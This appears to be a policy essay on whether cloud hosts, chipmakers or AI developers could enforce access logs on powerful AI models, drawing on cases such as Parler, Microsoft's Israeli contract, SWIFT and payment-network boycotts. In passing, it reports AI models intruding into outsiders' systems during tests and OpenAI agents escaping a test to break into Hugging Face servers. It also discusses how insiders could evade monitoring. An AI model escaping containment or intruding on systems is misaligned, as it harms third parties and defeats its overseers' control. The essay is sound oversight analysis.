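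Cloud hosts that don't build frontier models, such as Oracle, CoreWeave and TensorWave, look more independent, but those large enough to host a frontier developer tend to depend heavily on one for revenue. Oracle holds about $300 billion in signed contracts for AI computing, all from OpenAI, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), so it would need a very good reason to turn OpenAI away. TensorWave, a much smaller company, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

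### Who can threaten whom

How far a host can push a developer depends on how quickly each could replace the other. In an invented example, a developer does 70% of its computing at one host and provides a tenth of that host's cloud revenue. The developer needs six months to move, and brings new machines into use elsewhere at a steady rate over that time.

If the host gives n months' notice, the share of its normal computing that the developer lacks on the day of the cut-off is

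70% × (1 − n/6)

The gap then shrinks steadily to zero over the remaining 6 − n months, so the total loss is half the initial gap times the number of months it takes to close.

| Notice | Computing missing on the day of the cut-off | Total loss, in months of normal computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2.1 |
| One month | 58% | 1.5 |
| Three months | 35% | 0.5 |
| Six months | 0% | 0 |

The host loses 10% of its cloud revenue until it finds other tenants. While computing is scarce, it might fill the capacity steadily over three months and lose four to five days' worth of cloud revenue in total. If demand had collapsed and filling the capacity took a year, the loss would be about 18 days' worth.

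If a host cuts off a developer without notice, the developer loses more than two months of its computing and perhaps many of its customers, while the host's results for the year are slightly worse. The host therefore has far more leverage than the developer. Notice would quickly weaken that leverage. A fair process would give the developer time to answer the charge, but the developer could use that time to move to another host, and after six months the threat would have no force.

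The host's leverage in this example is limited because the developer keeps 30% of its computing at other hosts, where the chief executive can put the secret project. The host's threat gives the company a reason to keep a log, but anyone hiding something knows which machines the host can see. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts standardise and combine their reports so that customers can't escape oversight by splitting work among them. To close this gap for access logs, every host would have to demand receipts, and so would companies that run their own machines.

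Real developers are less exposed than the one in the example. According to AIStockWire, Oracle holds about 41% of the value of OpenAI's signed contracts and Microsoft about 34%. These contracts run for years, so the shares describe future spending better than current computing. Anthropic has spent years building software that moves its work between hosts and types of chip, which lowers its costs and its dependence on any one supplier. It has also begun leasing dedicated data centres, for which it expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Outside partners will supply the power and run the buildings, so they could still cut off its computing, but they will usually depend on a single very large tenant.

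Anthropic and SpaceX may depend on each other about equally. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. In the same quarter, one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported to be Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue. If the two sums are the same money, about half of Anthropic's computing spending went to SpaceX and provided about a third of SpaceX's revenue. Short-term capacity costs much more per unit than the rest, so Anthropic would lose less than half of its computing if SpaceX left. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cancellation would badly hurt both companies, which makes it harder for SpaceX to enforce a logging rule and easier for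 Anthropic to resist one.

Longer contracts restrain both sides. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computing. Anthropic therefore can't punish a strict host by taking its business elsewhere. But Zinner reports that Anthropic can end any of these agreements if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. A host that withheld computing because of a missing receipt might commit such a breach, unless the contract or a law had made receipts a condition of service. Amazon, for example, would risk losing up to $110 billion in guaranteed payments.

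Chrome lost almost nothing when it blocked a website, but a cloud host would lose a lot by refusing one of its biggest customers. Most AI computing probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, as Epoch AI argues, and a large host with many customers can survive losing one. But enforcing somebody else's access log earns a host nothing, so a threat to refuse service would probably be believable only if a law punished hosts for supplying customers that don't log access.

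### Amazon and Parler

Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, shows how fast a host can cut off a customer. On 9 January 2021, three days after supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services told Parler that it would suspend all services just before midnight the next day. Parler, which had claimed 15 million accounts, went offline that night.

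Amazon said it cut off Parler because Parler had failed to remove posts inciting violence, which broke Amazon's acceptable-use policy. Amazon said it had raised the problem repeatedly over several weeks. Parler said it learned of a breach only hours before losing service, but it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the next clause allowed Amazon to end service immediately if the customer had broken the rules, and Parler did not deny that it had. Parler also claimed that Amazon was conspiring to help its larger rival Twitter. The judge found almost no evidence of that and refused to order Amazon to restore service. Free-speech rights did not apply,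 since they bind governments and not private companies. Rosenblatt reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* (2021) that on the day of the ruling, ten days after the shutdown, Parler had only a bare-bones web page that relied on a Russian-owned service.

The Parler case suggests that a host's ordinary terms are enough for a refusal to hold up in court. If those terms required an access log, a host could probably cut off a small AI company overnight. The case offers less support for refusing a frontier developer. Amazon could find Parler's offending posts without looking inside its systems because they were public, whereas unlogged use of a model would not be publicly visible. A developer as large as Anthropic also negotiates its own contract, so the ordinary terms may not apply. And the claim of a conspiracy against a rival, which failed for Parler, would be more plausible against a host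 that competes with the customer it refuses, so Google would have to expect such a lawsuit if it ever cut off Anthropic.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Refusing a government is harder, and Microsoft's experience in 2025 is the best available test. On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The system had reportedly been running since 2022 and captured millions of calls a day.

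Microsoft opened a review and on 25 September switched off specified storage and AI services, on the grounds that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's president told employees of the decision in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). The company discussed the suspension with the Israeli defence ministry and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

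Microsoft's investigators relied on business records, which showed among other things how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and never looked at the recordings. Heim and colleagues expect a host to have roughly this much visibility, and for about three years it was not enough to make Microsoft act. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft might never have acted without those sources.

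The host's own staff may not have passed on all they knew either. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use, and whether employees there felt torn between the company and the military. The subsidiary's head has since left, and Microsoft is now reviewing how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. A government that wants to use an AI model secretly could insist that the machines be run only by people with clearances, who might then be unable to tell the host's management what they saw.

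Microsoft's refusal came too late to stop much. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, seven weeks before Microsoft switched anything off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian's report as reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The ministry has since shifted much of its cloud use to Amazon and Google, while keeping many of its other Microsoft products. Microsoft refused part of a government's business without losing the rest, which suggests that a narrow refusal need not end a host's relationship with a customer. But if the customer can move faster than the host can investigate, a refusal mostly just shifts the work to another host.

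Israel had also protected itself against refusals by the other two hosts. Amazon and Google won Nimbus, its government cloud contract, in 2021. An investigation by +972 Magazine, republished by The Wire, reports that leaked documents indicate the contract forbids them to restrict Israel's access, even if its use breaks their terms of service. The Guardian, quoted by Dawn, wrote that the companies "appear to have accepted" these controls. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* points out that Microsoft had no such agreement. Microsoft was the only one of the three to cut anything off.

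Any government with enough money can ask for a clause like that, including one whose leader wants to use AI in secret. A law requiring hosts to demand log receipts from every customer could override the clause, but the government would have to pass that law despite the inconvenience to itself, and then leave it in force.

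## Could a few AI developers enforce logging on themselves and one another?

AI developers can see each use of their models, which chipmakers and cloud hosts cannot. Their software already identifies the user behind each request, so it could also write a log entry, wait for a receipt and refuse to answer if none arrived. A developer can therefore check each use and refuse it immediately, about as well as Chrome can with certificates. It does much worse than Chrome on separation between the enforcer and the users, because the people whose use most needs recording run the company that would have to refuse them.

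### Binding its own staff

Some of the tools already exist. An appendix to Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers how the company monitors its internal use of its models, including reviews after the event and controls that block an action. These safeguards are aimed at models that misbehave, but a company could adapt them to monitor the people using the models.

Anthropic has also shown how thoroughly a developer can search its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The models were running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, so an access log would have marked the sessions as privileged. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by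 the scan. It found no other cases as serious as these four.

An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. It missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic already had but noticed only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. This is a good reason for outside review even when nobody is hiding anything. But if a company were hiding something, a reviewer who relied on it to gather the transcripts might never see the ones that mattered.

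METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test of such reviews, and METR has criticised the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not establish the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the claim on other grounds. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

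In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed only the internal version of Anthropic's August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They also found examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

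Anthropic withheld much more the following month. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and had held about fifteen interviews, all without payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

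Anthropic's reason is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to supply the unredacted report, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". An access log would create the same difficulty. A developer would have a plausible commercial reason to redact almost any entry, including those recording the chief executive's use, because the entries would show which teams were using which unreleased models, and how heavily.

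A reviewer who sees the private records can still expose a misleading summary. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it said a factor of more than two was plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

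However, METR cannot refuse anything. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This seems right, because a bank supervisor's powers come from the law, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, but METR's published criticisms count against this objection.

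Auditors also cannot yet confirm that an access log is complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper. An auditor who approved an access log today could say only that they had found no gaps in it.

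Legal duties might help, depending on what they cover. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require companies to publish their safety plans and protect whistleblowers, and would forbid them from lying about whether they had followed the plans. But the plans would only have to address two kinds of catastrophe: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that act against the intentions of their developers and users. They might not have to cover a chief executive using an obedient model to seize power.

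### Employees who might object

A log kept inside a company works only if some employee is willing to refuse a superior or tell an outsider that entries are missing. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows that such an employee could be fired.

The dispute followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers worked on seven questions agreed in advance during six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

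*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan 2026, Associated Press) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

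OpenAI did not say exactly what the researchers had done, so it isn't clear from public information who is right. Companies do have to punish real leaks. But anyone who maintains an access log will handle confidential records and sometimes discuss them with outsiders, and the company will decide whether a particular conversation was a breach. The public would have trouble telling a fair dismissal from a reprisal. The three researchers also fear that OpenAI's handling of their departure has discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if the dismissals were justified.

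A board of directors could in principle protect such employees, because it can overrule or replace a chief executive. Anthropic's structure provides more of this protection than most. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's plan to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost every other matter, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company they own. They can give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do, and keep that majority, which lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

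Public shareholders therefore could not force Anthropic to keep an access log against the founders' wishes, but the trust might be able to, through the directors it elects. This makes the board more independent of the founders than it would be at a company whose founder controls the board, but nobody has tested the arrangement in a conflict over the founders' own conduct. The trust's powers have no end date but can be amended, so the protection depends partly on how hard those powers are to change. Directors would also need to learn about a secret project before they could stop it, and the people running the project would control most of what the directors heard about it.

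### Binding customers

A developer can enforce logging much more easily on an ordinary customer. It can make an access log a condition of service and suspend the account if the receipts stop, and it loses little revenue by dropping one customer among thousands. For customers who buy the model through a cloud host, the developer would need the host's help.

Developers would find it harder to enforce logging on governments. The clearest example of a developer refusing a government's terms is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US defence department, though it was about limits on use, not logging.

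In 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out, but that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do.

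Anthropic held out, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the defence department and some others up to six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts defence contractors' use of its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

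Anthropic went to court, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. That ruling left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but able to work with other agencies. The company still had some relations with the administration. By mid-October it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

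The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Its annual revenue was running at about $14 billion in February, so even the full $200 million, paid in a single year, would have been under 2% of that. The supply-chain label threatened sales to every customer that also worked for the military, and Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic could survive this because its products were in such demand. A weaker developer might have given in, and other developers have now seen what can happen if they refuse.

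The case also showed that developers cannot always see how their models are used. An Anthropic executive told the court that the company could not read what military users typed into Claude on the department's classified systems, and could not switch the model off there. Officials are especially likely to use AI secretly on such systems, where Anthropic had contract terms but neither of the advantages that make a developer a promising enforcer. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and with security-cleared employees involved. Such an arrangement could support an access log, although security clearances could prevent those employees from speaking out as easily as they could a cloud host's employees.

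A government might accept a logging clause more readily than Anthropic's limits, because a log does not forbid any operation. The defence department's stated objection was to a supplier deciding what the military could do. But an official with something to hide has more reason to oppose logging, because a log could expose misconduct and nobody can check whether a written prohibition is followed.

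A government can also look for a developer that asks for less logging. If each of n developers would independently insist on a log with probability p, the chance that at least one would not is 1 − pⁿ.

| Chance that each developer insists | Two developers | Four developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51% | 76% | 88% |
| 90% | 19% | 34% | 47% |

The probabilities are invented. Real developers also watch one another, and seeing a rival punished probably makes each less likely to insist on logging. If the government can choose among several developers, it has a good chance of finding one that will do without the log, even when each is quite likely to insist on it.

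### Binding one another

Developers could remove this weakness by agreeing not to supply unlogged access. They could also agree to log their own staff's access, so that no company lost time or secrecy by being the only one to do it.

AI developers have little to withhold from a member that breaks a logging agreement. Browsers can enforce certificate logging because certificate authorities need browsers to accept their certificates, but a frontier developer has its own models and can do without a rival's. Expelling a developer from a shared scheme would mainly damage its reputation, unless customers, hosts or insurers required membership to do business with it. The more effective the developers made this penalty, the closer it would come to a boycott, which competition law restricts.

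American law generally lets a company decide on its own whom to deal with. The Sherman Act of 1890 applies when companies agree to restrain trade, and a joint refusal to deal can be such an agreement. Courts condemn some of these refusals, called boycotts, without weighing their benefits. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court limited that treatment mainly to cases where the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. In other cases, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

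A good purpose does not make a boycott lawful. *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) concerned dress designers who refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful even if the copying was illegal, because the designers had no right to set up a private enforcement system. Frontier developers that jointly cut off customers for failing to log would risk the same objection. A joint refusal aimed at a government can also be unlawful. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the court ruled against lawyers who stopped taking cases for poor defendants until the city of Washington raised their fees. Developers demanding a log would have a better defence, since they would not be asking for more money.

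Developers have already faced this problem over safety. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

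The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that competitors behaving alike is not enough on its own. Logging would be easier to defend than a slowdown, because a slowdown deprives customers of better products, while logging mostly adds some cost. Altman is right that any developer can start logging its own staff tomorrow without asking a competitor. Amodei's concern applies to the harder task of getting rivals to agree on what to do about a developer that won't.

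Most of the competition experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to specify which kinds of cooperation they consider harmless, but it would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers', which an exemption could. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal encouragement from officials gives no immunity, so signing a White House accord would not protect developers that later organised a boycott.

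A standards body lowers the risk by separating the rule from the refusal. It could publish what a valid access log must contain, certify any developer that met the standard, and leave each customer or host to decide whether to deal with an uncertified one. The CA/Browser Forum divides the work in roughly this way. Past cases suggest several precautions:

- Base the criteria on evidence. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners could sue after a trade association withheld its seal of approval, allegedly without objective tests, and gas companies refused to supply gas for the burners.
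- Keep one faction from controlling the vote. Makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a standards meeting with 230 people to block a plastic competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the court refused to shield them from liability.
- Hear the accused first. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange lost because it had made its members cut off two securities dealers without explanation or a hearing.

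A 2004 law gives some further protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. Courts must weigh the benefits of a body's work before ruling it illegal, and a body that has notified the authorities pays actual damages instead of triple damages.

Someone other than a competitor should also hold the records, because a rival could learn from an access log which customers a developer served and what its researchers were focusing on. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that developers could break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly with one another, and recommends an intermediary, either a government or a private body.

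Developers have worked through an intermediary before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That is encouraging for a shared logging standard, but the companies had volunteered for a one-month study and had not given METR, or one another, the power to stop anything.

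### Models that anyone can run

A logging standard would not cover open-weight models, even if every leading developer followed it. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable machines can run a copy. Ball notes that these developers often can't monitor how their models are used, and that people with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. Deleting logging code from the original software would be no harder.

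Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind. They are further behind the models insiders have, because leading developers keep stronger models that they have not released. The same lag also matters more when progress is faster. If models improve twice as fast as before, a six-month lag leaves a model as far behind as a one-year lag used to.

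That lag doesn't prevent some abuses. A security service could search millions of private messages with an older model on its own computers, without any developer seeing a request. But an open-weight model cannot by itself give a plotter the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about, because the plotter's opponents can run it too. Developers' logs would therefore cover the most dangerous models while they are still exclusive, although a plotter could avoid leaving a record once an open-weight model catches up.

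## Would the veto deepen the concentration of power that the logs are meant to check?

No chipmaker, cloud host or AI developer holds Chrome's position today, but a new law or a stricter contract could bring one of them close to it. That company could then stop other people from using the most powerful AI models. Access logs are meant to keep a few people from controlling those models in secret, so they would fail in their purpose if they gave a few other people control over who may use them.

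The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. An access log does not constrain powerful insiders unless somebody can refuse unlogged use.
2. Few organisations are in a position to refuse, and those few are already powerful.
3. The power to refuse unlogged use brings other powers with it.
4. Nobody checks the enforcer as closely as the enforcer checks everyone else.
5. So enforcing the logs shifts power to the enforcer, or to whoever commands it, and may leave power more concentrated than before.

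The claim that a log needs someone with a veto is mostly true, because nobody can confirm from a log alone that it is complete. Outsiders sometimes expose what a log leaves out, as the Guardian did with the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, and the log gives them something to compare their evidence with. But exposure depends on luck and usually comes late.

Few organisations could exercise the veto. Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips, five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and only a handful build frontier models. These companies are already powerful, so the argument that the veto would concentrate power further depends on how much enforcing logs would add to the power they have.

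### Five powers

An enforcer could gain five different powers, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

- To deny service. The enforcer can stop a company, an agency or a single person from using a model.
- To see patterns of use. The entries in an access log can give a lot away even without any conversations. A sudden rise in late-night use of an unreleased model could tell a competitor that a launch is near. The same rise at a military cyber command could warn a foreign government of an attack.
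- To add conditions. An enforcer that starts by demanding a receipt could later demand that customers stay out of a field of research, or drop a client it dislikes.
- To exempt its own use. An enforcer that also uses powerful models decides whether its own missing receipts matter.
- To be commanded. A government with jurisdiction over the enforcer can order it to use any of its other powers. Strictly speaking this power belongs to the government, but it grows with every power the enforcer acquires.

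The power to see patterns of use has no real counterpart on the web. Anyone can read the certificate logs, so Google learns little from them that its competitors can't learn too. An access log would hold commercial and military secrets and could not be public, so whoever is allowed to read it would have an advantage. An enforcer might check receipts without reading the entries behind them, as Chrome does, but it would still learn something about patterns of use from the number and timing of the receipts.

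### How governments take over a hub

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how private networks become tools of state power. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because that is cheapest and most useful. Over time, a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs to save money, and governments later discover other uses for them.

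The two political scientists distinguish two ways a government can use a hub. In the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can watch everyone, the government collects the information that passes through the hub. In the "chokepoint effect", it cuts an opponent off from the hub. A government can do these things only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub, and the laws and agencies to use that authority.

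Their main example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment instructions. In the early 1970s banks still relied on telegrams and telex, and the New York bank now called Citibank was developing a faster system of its own. Competitors feared having to depend on a single powerful company, so a group of European and American banks set up SWIFT in 1973 as a cooperative. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 SWIFT served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

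Governments first showed interest in SWIFT's records in 1992, when the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, asked for access to them. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks.

That position lasted until the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Treasury then concluded that it could compel SWIFT to hand over data, and SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a full copy of its records in Virginia. For years it secretly supplied the Treasury with information on international payments. When they found out, some European politicians objected on civil-liberties grounds, but European governments quietly accepted the programme as long as the United States shared what it found.

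About a decade after governments began using SWIFT for surveillance, they also used it to exclude banks. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. A US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT in February, and in March the European Union banned it from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. SWIFT disconnected them, which its chief executive called "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". It reconnected the banks as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. When President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018, SWIFT again cut off important Iranian banks under threat of American sanctions, although this time the EU opposed the move.

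SWIFT had detailed records of who was dealing with whom and the ability to cut people off, as the enforcer of an access log would. It was a cooperative with thousands of members and no obvious political ambitions. Its case is good evidence that an enforcer's own restraint doesn't determine how others will use its powers.

Governments do not always use a hub to shut people out. Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT with the internet, where American companies and cables carry a large part of the world's traffic. The US government used that position for surveillance on a huge scale but rarely to exclude anyone, because it believed that an open internet served American interests and it had few legal means of making technology companies exclude people. For AI computing, the export rules on chips and data centres already provide such means.

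Farrell and Newman's theory is a limited guide to access logs. It rests on two case histories, which they present as a test of whether the idea is plausible. It also concerns pressure on foreign countries, whereas the plotter an access log is meant to catch might be a head of state with targets at home.

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the US executive branch has great leverage over AI companies because it awards government contracts, licenses chip exports and enforces competition law. The companies therefore have reason to guess what officials want and provide it without being asked. The article also points out that the only public bodies able to look for AI models with hidden allegiances belong to the executive branch, which has no incentive to look for models loyal to itself.

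The same conflict would affect an access log. A president could ask the enforcer to overlook missing receipts from the White House, or to say which models congressional investigators had been using. The enforcer might do either unasked, having seen how the defence department treated Anthropic. FAI reasons from incentives and doesn't report that any AI company has given in to such pressure. The nearest precedent it cites is the Biden administration's campaign to make social media companies remove posts about the pandemic. Lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

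### Do conditions spread?

Payment companies provide the best evidence on whether a company that can refuse service will find new reasons to refuse it. Few online businesses can operate without Visa and Mastercard, and campaigners and politicians are aware of this.

#### WikiLeaks, 2010

In late 2010 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing classified American diplomatic cables from a collection of about 250,000. Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Bank of America stopped processing donations to it, and Amazon stopped hosting its website (Daly, 2014, *Internet Privatization, WikiLeaks, and Free Expression*). No court had ordered them to do so or found that WikiLeaks had broken the law.

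The pressure came from American politicians and officials. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, called on companies to drop WikiLeaks. When Visa and PayPal followed Amazon in dropping it, his spokesperson said he was "encouraged", according to the Mail & Guardian. A PayPal vice-president said the company had acted after seeing a State Department letter to WikiLeaks that called the group's activities illegal, according to MPR News' *Hackers strike at MasterCard to support WikiLeaks* (2010).

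WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue. It had little legal recourse in the United States, where free-speech rights do not bind private companies, as Parler later found. Daly cites other scholars who observed that refusals by private companies could therefore contain the leak more effectively than anything the government could lawfully have done.

The European Commission also declined to help. DataCell, the Icelandic company that handled the donations, complained that the card companies had broken competition law. In a preliminary decision in 2012, the Commission said this was unlikely and that the companies probably had good reason to protect their brands and avoid criminal liability.

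DataCell did better in Iceland, where the Supreme Court ordered Valitor, the local partner of Visa and Mastercard, in April 2013 to resume payments within 15 days or be fined about $6,800 a day, according to American Banker's *WikiLeaks Sees Credit Card Donations Return After Court Ruling*. Card donations resumed more than two years after they had stopped. WikiLeaks' PayPal account was still frozen, Daily Maverick reported.

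#### Pornhub, 2020

Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020) reports that the two companies blocked payments to the pornography site on 10 December 2020, after the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof investigated videos of rape and child abuse there. Conservative and religious groups had also been campaigning against the site. Vice points out that the decision took a steady income from people who sold their own videos there legally.

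Visa partly reversed its decision within weeks. It restored payments to other sites belonging to Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, if they offered only professionally produced films, but not to Pornhub, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Reinstates Card Use On Some MindGeek Sites, Pornhub Still Banned*.

In August 2022 both networks extended their refusal to TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising business. Mastercard (2022) said a court ruling had revealed that advertising revenue was indirectly funding Pornhub. Visa's *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* disagrees with the ruling but says it had created uncertainty about TrafficJunky's role. The extension was close to the original purpose, since a site that can't charge its users may depend on advertising. It also suggests that fear of liability can lead a company to refuse more than it otherwise would.

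#### Steam and itch.io, 2025

The dispute over video games had less to do with crime. On 11 July 2025 Collective Shout, which campaigns against pornography, published a letter urging PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop serving gaming platforms that sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Four days later Steam, a large online shop for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content", according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. The group had relied on user-added labels to claim that the platforms hosted hundreds of such games.

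A smaller shop, itch.io, went further and hid all its adult content from search and browsing, including material that nobody had complained about. In its statement, *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io apologised for the sudden change and attributed it to scrutiny from payment processors. On 31 July it began relisting free adult content, but not paid content, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Itch.io is relisting free NSFW content today, but paid content remains delisted*.

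None of the payment companies accepted responsibility. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denies that it evaluated any game or required any restriction, and says its network allows all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly. According to Gameranx, Valve had told the payment processors that it tried to sell any legal game, but they rejected this, citing a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Stripe, which processes payments for itch.io, blamed its banks.

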